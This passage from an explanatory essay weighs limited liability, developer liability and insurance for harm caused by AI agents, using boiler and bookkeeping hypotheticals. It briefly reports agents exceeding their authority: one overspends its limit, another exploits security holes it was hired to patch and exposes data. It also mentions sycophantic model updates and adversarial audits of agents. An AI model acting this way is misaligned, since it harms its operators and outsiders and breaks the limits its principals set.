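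Halving the chance of this defect would be worth $500,000 a year to society but only $1,000 to Marcus. His corporate structure no longer matters, because he would lose his whole $2 million whether it is in one company or 100. He probably couldn't fix the model anyway. The developer could, but Zucca argues that current liability rules make developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

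Zucca compares this arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. If the lender keeps no stake, it has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. In the AI version, the developer is like the lender because it creates the risk. The companies using the model cover the first losses with whatever capital they have. Victims are like investors with senior claims, who lose money only after that capital is gone. But investors choose what to buy and can demand a lower price for a bad bundle of loans, whereas the people in Marcus's buildings never agreed to take on the risk.

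Securitisation rules require someone, usually the originator, to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca notes that this minimum serves a different purpose, and uses it to show how far existing practice is from what efficient care would require of developers. In the boiler example, Marcus's companies can pay $2 million of the $1 billion. A developer that kept 5% of the remaining $998 million would save about $25,000 a year by halving the risk, so it would turn down a $100,000 fix worth $500,000 to society.

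Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that its customers cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it should bear all the harm caused by defects in its model, including the part its customers could have paid. This is presumably because customers would pay more for a model they could see was safer, but cannot reward safety work they can't see.

He also criticises capital rules that aim only at solvency. European insurance regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. In Marcus's case, a company with one agent has no fire in 99.9% of years, so the rule would require no capital for fires. The shared defect also causes harm in only one year in 1,000, so the rule would require no capital for that either. But if one company ran all 100 agents and the fires were independent, it would have at least one fire in about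 9.5% of years and would need $10 million, even though the expected harm is the same in all three cases.

### Comparing the remedies

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can work if the law makes several changes together. The law would need to combine the liability of entities under common control, hold developers liable for defects and make them keep enough capital to pay, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. The table applies these remedies and two others to Marcus's boilers.

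| Remedy | What one alarm saves Marcus when fires are independent (worth $5,000 to society) | What halving the shared risk saves whoever pays (worth $500,000 to society) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 100 companies with $20,000 each | $10 | $1,000 |
| $10 million of capital in every company | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Linked companies treated as one | About $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Marcus personally liable, with $5 million including his companies | About $2,500 | $2,500 |
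| Developer liable for defects and able to pay $1 billion | $10, unless the developer insists on alarms | $500,000 |
| Claims against each agent's own $20,000 | $10 | $1,000 |

Full capital looks best in the table, but Marcus would have to put up $1 billion. Much less capital would be enough to make him buy the alarms. At $400,000 per company, an alarm saves him the $200 it costs. Under a negligence rule that treated a missing alarm as careless, $200,000 would be enough, because buying the alarm would remove his liability. If a single company ran all the agents, about $440,000 in total would be enough. But with any of these smaller amounts, the victims of a $10 million fire would still go mostly unpaid, even though the capital rule produces the right amount of care.

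Capital requirements also exclude people who ought to be in business. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would keep out owners who could easily pay for the expected harm. In his 2005 model, the best minimum is always lower than the harm an accident could cause. Most American states had abandoned minimum capital requirements by 1986, including Kentucky, which had required just $1,000, so Delaware's capital test for AICs would revive an old idea.

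The state could also order Marcus to install alarms. Shavell regards direct safety regulation as useful but limited, because a regulator has to know which precautions work. Perhaps nobody knows yet which precautions work best for AI agents. An alarm rule also wouldn't stop owners from running agents whose benefits don't justify the risk that remains with alarms installed.

Treating linked companies as one costs little and undoes the split without requiring Marcus to raise more money, but it works only if someone finds the links. Marcus could ask 99 friends to own a company each, or put foreign companies between himself and the agents. A public register of owners would help, but if the friends really owned the companies and kept the profits, they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary small investors. Combining the companies also does not address a shared defect, as the table shows.

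Making owners personally liable lets victims collect from assets outside the companies. Fagan suggests that courts could hold a parent company liable for failing to supervise or train an AI system carefully, or make it strictly liable for everything the system does. Arbel and colleagues would instead give the owners of their proposed A-corps the usual limited liability, unless there is evidence against it. Zucca's argument about cheap splitting is a reason to reconsider limited liability, at least when an owner controls dozens of A-corps. Shavell adds that liability should extend to someone else only if that person has assets at stake and can control the risk. Marcus can control the risk by installing alarms, but someone with 1% of the shares can't, and she might never have invested if she could lose her house over a fire.

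### Making the developer pay

The developer often meets both of Shavell's conditions. It can change the model, and it is likely to have more money than a company with $20,000. It could also require its customers to install alarms, or charge them more if they don't. For shared defects, the developer is the only party in the table that has a strong incentive without every small company having to hold large reserves.

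The claim is hard to prove because negligence generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that developers have as much trouble foreseeing harm as users do, since they cannot predict which false output a model will give to a new input. The paper argues that being able to foresee harm in general terms may establish some duty of care but doesn't determine how to divide the blame. It proposes using logs of the interaction between human and AI as the main evidence.

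The division of fault matters a great deal when one party cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a rule under which a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well as its own. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and the fault is split between the business that deployed an AI system, which can pay, and the user, who cannot. If the business is 60% at fault, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from it. If it is 50% at fault, she gets $50,000, and at 30% she gets $30,000.

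If a court applied the same rule to one of Marcus's fires and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer would pay $3 million, Marcus's company would pay $20,000, and the victims would not recover the remaining $6.98 million. The developer would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on persuading the jury that the missing alarm was more to blame than the model.

Strict liability for defects would remove the dispute over whether the harm was foreseeable, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that nobody expects to be perfect. Even a large developer might not have $1 billion to spare after a bad year, so Zucca would require it to hold capital. Open models are a harder case, because a hobbyist who released one for free and lost track of who had modified it may have neither the money to cover the harm nor control over the model.

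### Ships, slaves and wolves

The remedies so far all need a human or a company to pay. For cases where nobody can find one, Leibo and colleagues propose extending the maritime rule mentioned earlier, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship. A court could similarly seize an AI system's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

Arrest works for ships because a ship is valuable, can't be copied and eventually has to enter a port. Owners often quickly put up security for the claim to get the ship back. Seizing one copy of a program puts much less pressure on an owner who has another copy on a different server. Freezing the program's wallet or hosting account would put more pressure on the owner, but in the boiler example, a court would still find only $20,000.

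Even a real ship can be worth very little after an accident, and American law lets some shipowners limit what they owe to the ship's value after the voyage plus the income from that voyage. The *Titanic*'s owners relied on this rule in New York, where the ship's lifeboats were all that remained of value.

Roman law had an arrangement closer to the AI case. A slave could not own property, but a master could let him manage a separate fund, the *peculium*, and trade with it. If the slave failed to pay for a shipment of oil, the seller could sue the master, generally for no more than the fund was worth. This limit let masters do business through slaves without risking everything they owned, much as limited liability protects shareholders now.

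The precedent comes from a system that treated humans as property, and it has other serious limits. The fund still belonged to the master, who could subtract what the slave owed him before other creditors got anything, so it resembles an AI-managed company more than a self-owning AI. The fund also dealt with the slave's contracts. If a slave damaged someone's property, the master generally had to pay or hand over the slave, and handing over a copy of a boiler program would not compensate the victim. Finally, many slaves had a reason to protect the money because they hoped to buy their freedom with it, and an AI agent may have no such reason.

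Shavell suggests criminal penalties for cases where assets can't cover the harm, since prison can deter people who have no assets left to lose. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Argentina's "non-human corporations" on the grounds that prison means nothing to a machine. President Milei replied that authorities could fine such an entity, disable it, seize its assets or dissolve it. But fines and seizures can't collect more than the entity owns, and dissolving a company is a weak threat when a new one costs almost nothing. Disabling the agent is the best of these options, if the authorities can do it.

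Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a Harvard group's scheme that similarly separates AI systems someone can answer for from those nobody can. The scheme borrows from medieval English animal law. It compares low-risk systems with owners to Pomeranians and dangerous ones to pit bulls, and in both cases the owner pays for the harm. Harmless systems without owners are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated. Dangerous systems without owners are like wolves, which people killed. Stopping a dangerous self-owning AI that has no money may likewise be more realistic than suing it.

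### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament made the best-known proposal to have robots pay for their own accidents in a February 2017 resolution. It asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

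Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected later that year, in *Of, for, and by the People*, that humans could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. Companies already offer such a shield, as Marcus has found, so the objection is partly about limited liability in general. But an electronic person could be worse than a company if, like Chesterman's self-driving car, it let a solvent manufacturer redirect victims' claims to a machine with no money. The resolution's insurance scheme and fund would have helped victims, but they could do so without making the robot a person.

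Granting legal personhood by degrees creates another problem. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* criticises a framework in which a more capable AI system gets broader legal status and better shields its developer from liability. This would give developers a reason to release highly autonomous systems more aggressively, even though these may be the hardest to control.

Novelli still defends legal personhood for AI on functional grounds, chiefly because of what it could do for liability. The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who is also behind Delaware's AIC, think courts can achieve much of the same result without it. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* reports their view that a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a developer, a business or a user without deciding that the system is a person. This gives the victim someone to sue, though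 the defendant may be one of Marcus's companies.

Europe has moved in the same direction. By October 2020 the European Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Pizzetti notes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the European Union now treats even the most advanced ones as products. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue whoever was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

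The main European measure left is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, which is close to what Zucca wants from developers. But only humans can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, lost data and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. If the model was defective, an office worker burned in one of Marcus's fires could claim against the developer, but the company that owned the building could not, nor could a bakery fined over its sales tax.

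## Can insurers price the risk of AI agents?

Insurance could pay the bakery when the company behind its bookkeeper has run out of money, but only if an insurer offers a policy that the company can afford. Insurers can probably price an AI agent's everyday mistakes, but a defect that makes thousands of agents fail together is much harder to price.

A risk is easiest to insure when it meets five conditions:

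- The insurer has many customers with similar risks.
- One customer's loss doesn't make another's much more likely.
- Both sides can measure a loss in money.
- There have been enough past losses to predict future ones.
- The customer has only limited control over whether a loss happens.

House fires mostly meet the conditions for an insurable risk. A city has thousands of similar houses, a kitchen fire rarely spreads across town, builders can estimate the cost of repairs, and insurers have records going back generations. An owner could burn down her own house for the insurance money, but that is a crime and few people try it.

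### Ten thousand policies

For AI agents, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It should expect 100 losses a year, costing $10 million in total, or $1,000 per policy.

If the losses are independent, there will usually be close to 100 of them. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 losses, and $13 million is enough for all but about one year in a thousand. The insurer therefore needs a cushion of about $3 million above the expected cost. Selling more policies reduces the cushion needed per policy. With 20,000 policies, the expected cost doubles, but the cushion only has to grow to about $4.5 million.

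Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and that each year a defect has a 1% chance of triggering every policy at once. The expected cost is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, and selling more policies only increases that loss.

The table assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year on the money in the cushion, and it leaves out the insurer's other expenses. The middle row divides the customers equally among three models, each with its own 1% chance of a defect.

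| | Expected cost per year | Enough for all but one year in 1,000 | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $10 million | About $13 million | About $1,030 |
| Three models | $10 million | About $333 million | About $4,200 |
| One model | $10 million | $1 billion | About $10,900 |

Hardly anyone would pay $10,900 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Real losses would be a mixture of the first and last rows, but the last row would largely determine how much money the insurer needs. Even if the shared defect had only a 0.2% chance of happening and the other losses were independent, the insurer would need about $1 billion to meet the same standard.

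### How AI agents compare

The market for AI models looks most like the middle row. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. An update like this can change the behavior of many agents on the same day, which doesn't happen with human employees.

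The shared cause can also be legal. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeals court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something they had thought was safe. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

Failures may also be less correlated than the market shares suggest. Each developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model gives wrong answers without any sign of failure, because nobody knows to switch.

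AI agents come a little closer to meeting the first condition. There are many of them, but a coding agent that can delete a company's database has little in common with a voice agent that gives financial advice. Even two voice agents that look the same to a customer can carry very different risks if only one has good filters and a human who checks difficult cases.

Some losses are easy to measure. The bakery owes the $20,000 stated in the tax office's letter. In other cases the damage is unclear, or nobody can work out what caused it. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Possible losses also vary widely in size. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$812, while the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for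 at least $110 million over false claims in its AI search summaries, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Past claims are a poor guide to future losses because agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at the beginning. Lawsuits often take years to settle, so an insurer setting a price in 2027 would be relying mainly on claims involving agents that nobody uses any more.

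Customers also have a lot of control over the risk. Dana decides how much her bookkeeping agent may spend and how much of its work she checks, and after buying a policy she may stop reviewing a sample every week. Insurers call this moral hazard. A related problem is adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to have losses are the most eager to buy cover. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who help to buy insurance for companies. Firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure were more interested in cover. With an AI-managed company, the insurer might also have to rely on an application form filled in by the agent it is trying to assess.

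Jia and colleagues also assess generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. They find the most serious problems with the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and how much less insurers know than their customers. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, and they don't conclude that the risk is uninsurable.

### Pricing from tests

If past claims are out of date, an insurer can test the agent instead. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, bases the price of its AI cover on the model's error rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has auditors try to make an agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires new tests every quarter. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent has done,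 along with where it works and how much its customers could lose.

This approach suits frequent, small errors. Suppose Dana's agent files a monthly return for each of her 300 clients, or 3,600 a year. An insurer tests it on 3,000 sample returns, and it gets them all right. By a standard statistical rule, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. But at a rate just below that, the agent would still file three or four wrong returns a year. If each one led to a $20,000 fine, the fines would average almost $72,000 a year. So even after a perfect score, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $72,000 a year. A larger test would narrow the range, and it would cost little if a program can check the answers.

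More testing is much less useful for defects that all customers of a model share. If the model passes the same test for a thousand customers, the insurer learns little more about its hidden flaws than if it had passed for one. When the developer updates the model, the insurer has to assess it again.

### The new exclusions

Most policies that might pay for an AI agent's mistakes were written before anyone sold AI agents, and do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Silent cover can benefit customers, because an insurer may have to pay for a risk it did not think to exclude. But the insurer has not charged for that risk, and neither side knows whether the policy covers it until there is a claim.

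In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. They also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. National Law Review describes the three forms:

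| Form | What it removes when generative AI causes the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The choice of form would matter a great deal to Marcus. If his boiler agents run on a language model, CG 40 47 would probably remove his cover for the fires they cause, while CG 40 48 would leave it in place. CG 35 08 is more relevant to the firm that sold him the agents. None of the forms would affect Dana much, because her general liability policy was never likely to pay a tax fine, which is neither an injury nor property damage.

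CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition doesn't distinguish a chatbot that drafts a birthday message from an agent that runs a boiler. The exclusion applies to any injury "arising out of" such a system. A defamation claim over a leaflet might therefore fall outside the policy because the designer asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph, although courts have yet to test this.

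It is hard to say how many businesses have lost cover. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records across 49 states by the middle of the year. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without ever using it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that AIG and Chubb have the option to use Verisk's forms. AIG said it automatically adopts Verisk's standard forms.

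Verisk is considering a further exclusion aimed at AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has written to leading insurers saying that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and it plans to steer clients away from insurers that exclude it. Marsh's opposition is expected because brokers represent insurance buyers, but the company is large enough for its threat to have some influence on insurers.

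### When nobody has been hacked

Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by a company's own AI agent, because it usually pays after a specific security event, such as a stranger breaking into a network or an employee stealing data. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security holes. The agent exploits one of the holes, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker, and the company itself gave the agent access.

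The same problem arises when Dana's agent ignores its $500 limit and buys a $6,000 software licence. The agent used her email address and credit card, so there was no break-in for a cyber insurer to cover. Nobody stole the money, so a crime policy may not pay either. Her professional liability policy, which pays when clients sue her over bad work, doesn't cover the loss because no client has complained.

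That policy should be the right one for the bakery's $20,000 claim. Even so, National Law Review warns that an insurer might argue that Dana was relying on a program's output, not exercising the professional judgement it had agreed to insure. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, adds that this kind of policy generally requires a wrongful act by the business. The claimant has to show that the business failed to do something the law or a contract required of it, not just that the agent went wrong.

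Stewarts expects the victim of an AI agent's attack to be better placed to claim on its insurance than the agent's operator. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, so a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, may well be able to claim. The operator's own cyber policy won't automatically pay for harm to outsiders.

Many policies also exclude deliberate harm. Stewarts argues that an agent's unexpected attack should not count as its operator's intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a human state of mind. This would be harder to argue for one of Delaware's proposed AICs, because the draft law presumes that the agent intended what it did. The presumption is meant to help victims hold the company responsible, but an insurer could cite it as a reason not to pay. The drafters could avoid this by stating that the presumption does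 not affect insurance.

Even when a policy clearly applies, the payout can vary greatly depending on whether losses count as one event or many. Suppose Dana's insurer pays up to $1 million per event, after she has paid the first $25,000. Her agent then uses the wrong tax rate for all 300 clients, who lose $20,000 each. If the error counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million towards the $6 million bill. If it counts as 300 events, each loss is below $25,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Marcus would prefer his $10 million fires to count as separate events, because each fire would then have its own limit.

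Insurers are rewriting some of this language. According to Claims Journal, Beazley, QBE and MSIG are all reviewing their cyber policies, and most of the market is clarifying how existing terms apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says it is developing new cover as new risks appear. These assurances do little for a company whose agent misused access it had been given. If an agent worked as designed but made a costly decision, some insurers may classify the loss as non-cyber. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies.

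Cyber insurers' usual safety checks don't work well for AI agents either. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls, such as stronger logins or timely software updates, would not have helped in 329 of them. Her company has an interest in this result, but it is easy to believe, because Dana's agent can log in with the right password, be authorized to file a tax return, and still file an incorrect one.

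### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly promises to pay for certain AI-related losses. Published terms are thin, especially on limits.

| Product | Who can buy it | What triggers payment | Limit | How the insurer tests the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | AI providers and businesses that use AI | For the buyer's own losses, a financial loss from an AI failure, with no lawsuit needed | Up to $50 million | Experts review the system, and the price depends on the model's error rate |
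| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents and companies that use them | An agent causes harm, for example by leaking customers' data or misquoting tax information | No published figure known | Audits that try to make the agent fail, with quarterly tests for certification |
| Testudo | Businesses exposed to AI risks; detailed terms not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Cowbell's AI Liability Insurance, due on 1 January 2027 | Small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting without required approval | No published figure known | Not known |

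Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe each system is, so a company could save money by fixing what the auditors find. AIUC and Testudo both have links to Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace. Another start-up, Armilla, sells cover for legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or performs worse than it should. Two Lloyd's syndicates back this cover.

Cowbell's policy comes closest to filling the gap left by cyber insurance. National Law Review reports that it is designed to cover misdirected transactions, runaway charges for AI usage, the cost of correcting bad output, and claims by outsiders. It might cover Dana's $6,000 licence. Cowbell already sells a separate cyber policy, Prime One, that includes AI incidents and has a limit of $10 million. SC Media's *Cowbell Cyber launches new insurance for advanced digital risks* says Prime One is for companies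 with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion, far above Dana's $720,000.

Econofact notes that most AI policies are fairly limited and that many of the risks they name may already have been covered under older policies. Explicit coverage is still more valuable to a buyer than a good argument that an older policy applies. But the policyholder in each case is a business. An AI system with no human or company behind it could not sign the application, even if it had a perfect test score and could pay the premium.

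### How far the market could grow

The best evidence for optimism is that agents seem to be causing fewer incidents per use. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025, reported incidents involving leading AI systems doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, which implies that incidents per use fell by roughly 80% over the two years. The data are noisy, public reports miss many incidents, and AIUC sells AI insurance. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the incidents were. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues think the worst individual losses are growing even as the incident rate falls.

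Insurers have made dangerous activities safer before. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began a project that pooled claims records to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts give the project much of the credit. Trout and colleagues hope that AI insurers could learn faster, because a cycle of development and use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars. But a lesson about one AI model may be useless for its successor, whereas anaesthetists could apply theirs for decades because patients' bodies stayed the same.

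Demand for AI insurance is high, at least in surveys. Over 90% of the people Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered these risks. Some of them will learn that it doesn't when they make a claim, and may then be more likely to buy separate coverage.

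The largest buyers want much more cover than insurers supply. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's $50 million would pay for 5% of the $1 billion loss from the shared boiler defect. Trout and colleagues believe large companies could assemble billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share their incident data and agree on standards. For catastrophes above about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover and look to governments to provide it.

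More immediately, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This makes sense for the insurer because it removes the risk of a $1 billion year and leaves mostly independent mistakes, which it can cover for about $1,030. But the exclusion would cause many disputes, since without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model failed or the customer set it up badly. Dana would also lose cover for the accident she can least afford. If a flaw in the developer's model made all 300 returns wrong, her insurer would owe nothing, and her clients would have to recover their $6 million from her or the developer.

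## Should insurance be a condition of AI autonomy?

Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. A legislature could apply a similar rule to AI agents, allowing an agent to trade without supervision only while an insurer covered the harm it might cause. Insurers would then largely decide which agents became independent.

RNWY's *Should AI Have Property Rights* (2026) comes closest to proposing that insurance be a condition of AI autonomy. It describes a chain in which an AI system needs a verifiable identity to build a reputation, a reputation to get insurance, and insurance to take part legitimately in the economy. P. A. Lopez of the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for AI legal rights, thinks that one willing jurisdiction would be enough to start and that insurance companies would handle enforcement. RNWY builds the identity systems this plan needs,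 and the institute is helping to build RNWY, so neither is neutral. Most other advocates of compulsory AI insurance want developers, not AI systems, to buy it.

### How an insurer can regulate

Suppose Dana's bookkeeping agent may work unsupervised only if it has insurance. An insurer tests the agent and expects its errors to cost $72,000 a year. It offers to cut the premium by $60,000 if a second program checks every return before filing. The program costs $10,000 a year, so Dana installs it. If the agent later fails its tests, the insurer can refuse to renew the policy, and Dana would then have to go back to supervising the agent herself.

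But insurance also creates moral hazard, because insured companies have less reason to take care. Insurers can counter this with inspections, safety conditions and deductibles (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays), and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He expects insurance to do the most good where companies were already taking too little care because they were judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they might owe), racing their rivals or overconfident. He expects it to do less for products that mainly hurt their own buyers, who already have good reason to avoid them.

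Insurers have long encouraged their customers to reduce risk. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire insurance mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 and that encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick. They expect AI insurance to spread partly without compulsion, because small AI companies need it to win business customers and must have safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, where Trout works, so all three stand to benefit if AI insurance spreads.

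Customers can't be relied on to demand insurance when the danger falls on other people. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company without harming its own developer or user. Weil would therefore require the developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance.

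Weil offers this as an improvement on having developers hire private auditors licensed by the government, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026. He expects developers to shop around for lenient auditors, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it has to pay the claims if it approves an unsafe developer.

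Under Weil's plan, each policy would cover a developer's whole operation for a year. A major new training run or a decision to release a model's weights would require a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Weil thinks neither task requires expert judgement about which models are safe.

Setting the minimum would take more judgement than he acknowledges. If the law required a $25,000 policy for Dana's agent, almost any bookkeeping program could still enter the market, while a $6 million requirement would make the insurer consider what happens if the returns of all 300 clients are wrong at once. Legislators would also have to decide which exclusions to permit. If a compulsory policy could exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, the agent could satisfy the law while its worst accident remained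 uninsured.

Trout, writing alone, prefers a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised mutual. He would bar pure captives (insurers that a company sets up to insure itself), presumably because they put no outsider's money at risk. With only one mutual, no rival insurer could win customers by relaxing the standards. However, a developer that the mutual refused could not buy this cover elsewhere, and its competitors would own the mutual.

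Insurers could also help enforce rules written by others. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested a way to strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. An insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported internally.

### Cars, ships and reactors

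Motor insurers reward safe driving. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) mentions that they advise drivers and offer discounts. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the IIHS part of the credit for a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century.

These are benefits of insurance, though, and don't show that making it compulsory made anyone safer. A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found evidence that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. The clearest benefit of compulsory motor insurance is that victims get some compensation, though often not much, as many states require only about $25,000 of cover per injured person.

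Shipping is closer to what Lopez has in mind. Since 1855, shipowners have insured each other through mutual clubs, which now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, explains that a club can charge more or refuse cover if a member breaks its safety rules. The clubs share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Many countries require ships to have this kind of insurance, so expulsion from a club can keep a member's ships out of much of the world's trade.

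Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, health care and hiring. Membership would be compulsory for heavy users, such as an organisation that makes over 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI. Victims could claim from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool could recover the money from a member that had broken the rules. This would help someone who couldn't tell whether the software company or its customer had made the mistake. However, faults in an AI system are harder for an inspector to see than faults in a ship, such as a rusty hull.

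Reactor operators have to insure against much larger accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators carry private insurance, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every licensed reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With about 95 reactors, that would raise roughly $15 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so victims depend on the government for losses above the cap.

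Europe's Paris Convention also uses layers but requires a much smaller total. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the layers are at least €700 million in private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

When operators share the cost of a catastrophe, each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports a proposal to make frontier AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophes in the same way. The companies might then monitor one another, share safety technology and form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

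The nuclear precedent partly supports this. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, but they did so in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island and several years after Congress had made them share the cost of accidents. Government inspectors also supervise every plant, so it is hard to say how much insurance has contributed to reactor safety. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout draws on the nuclear case to argue for compulsory AI insurance, but he doesn't claim that it could fully replace regulation.

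### Terrorism and hacking

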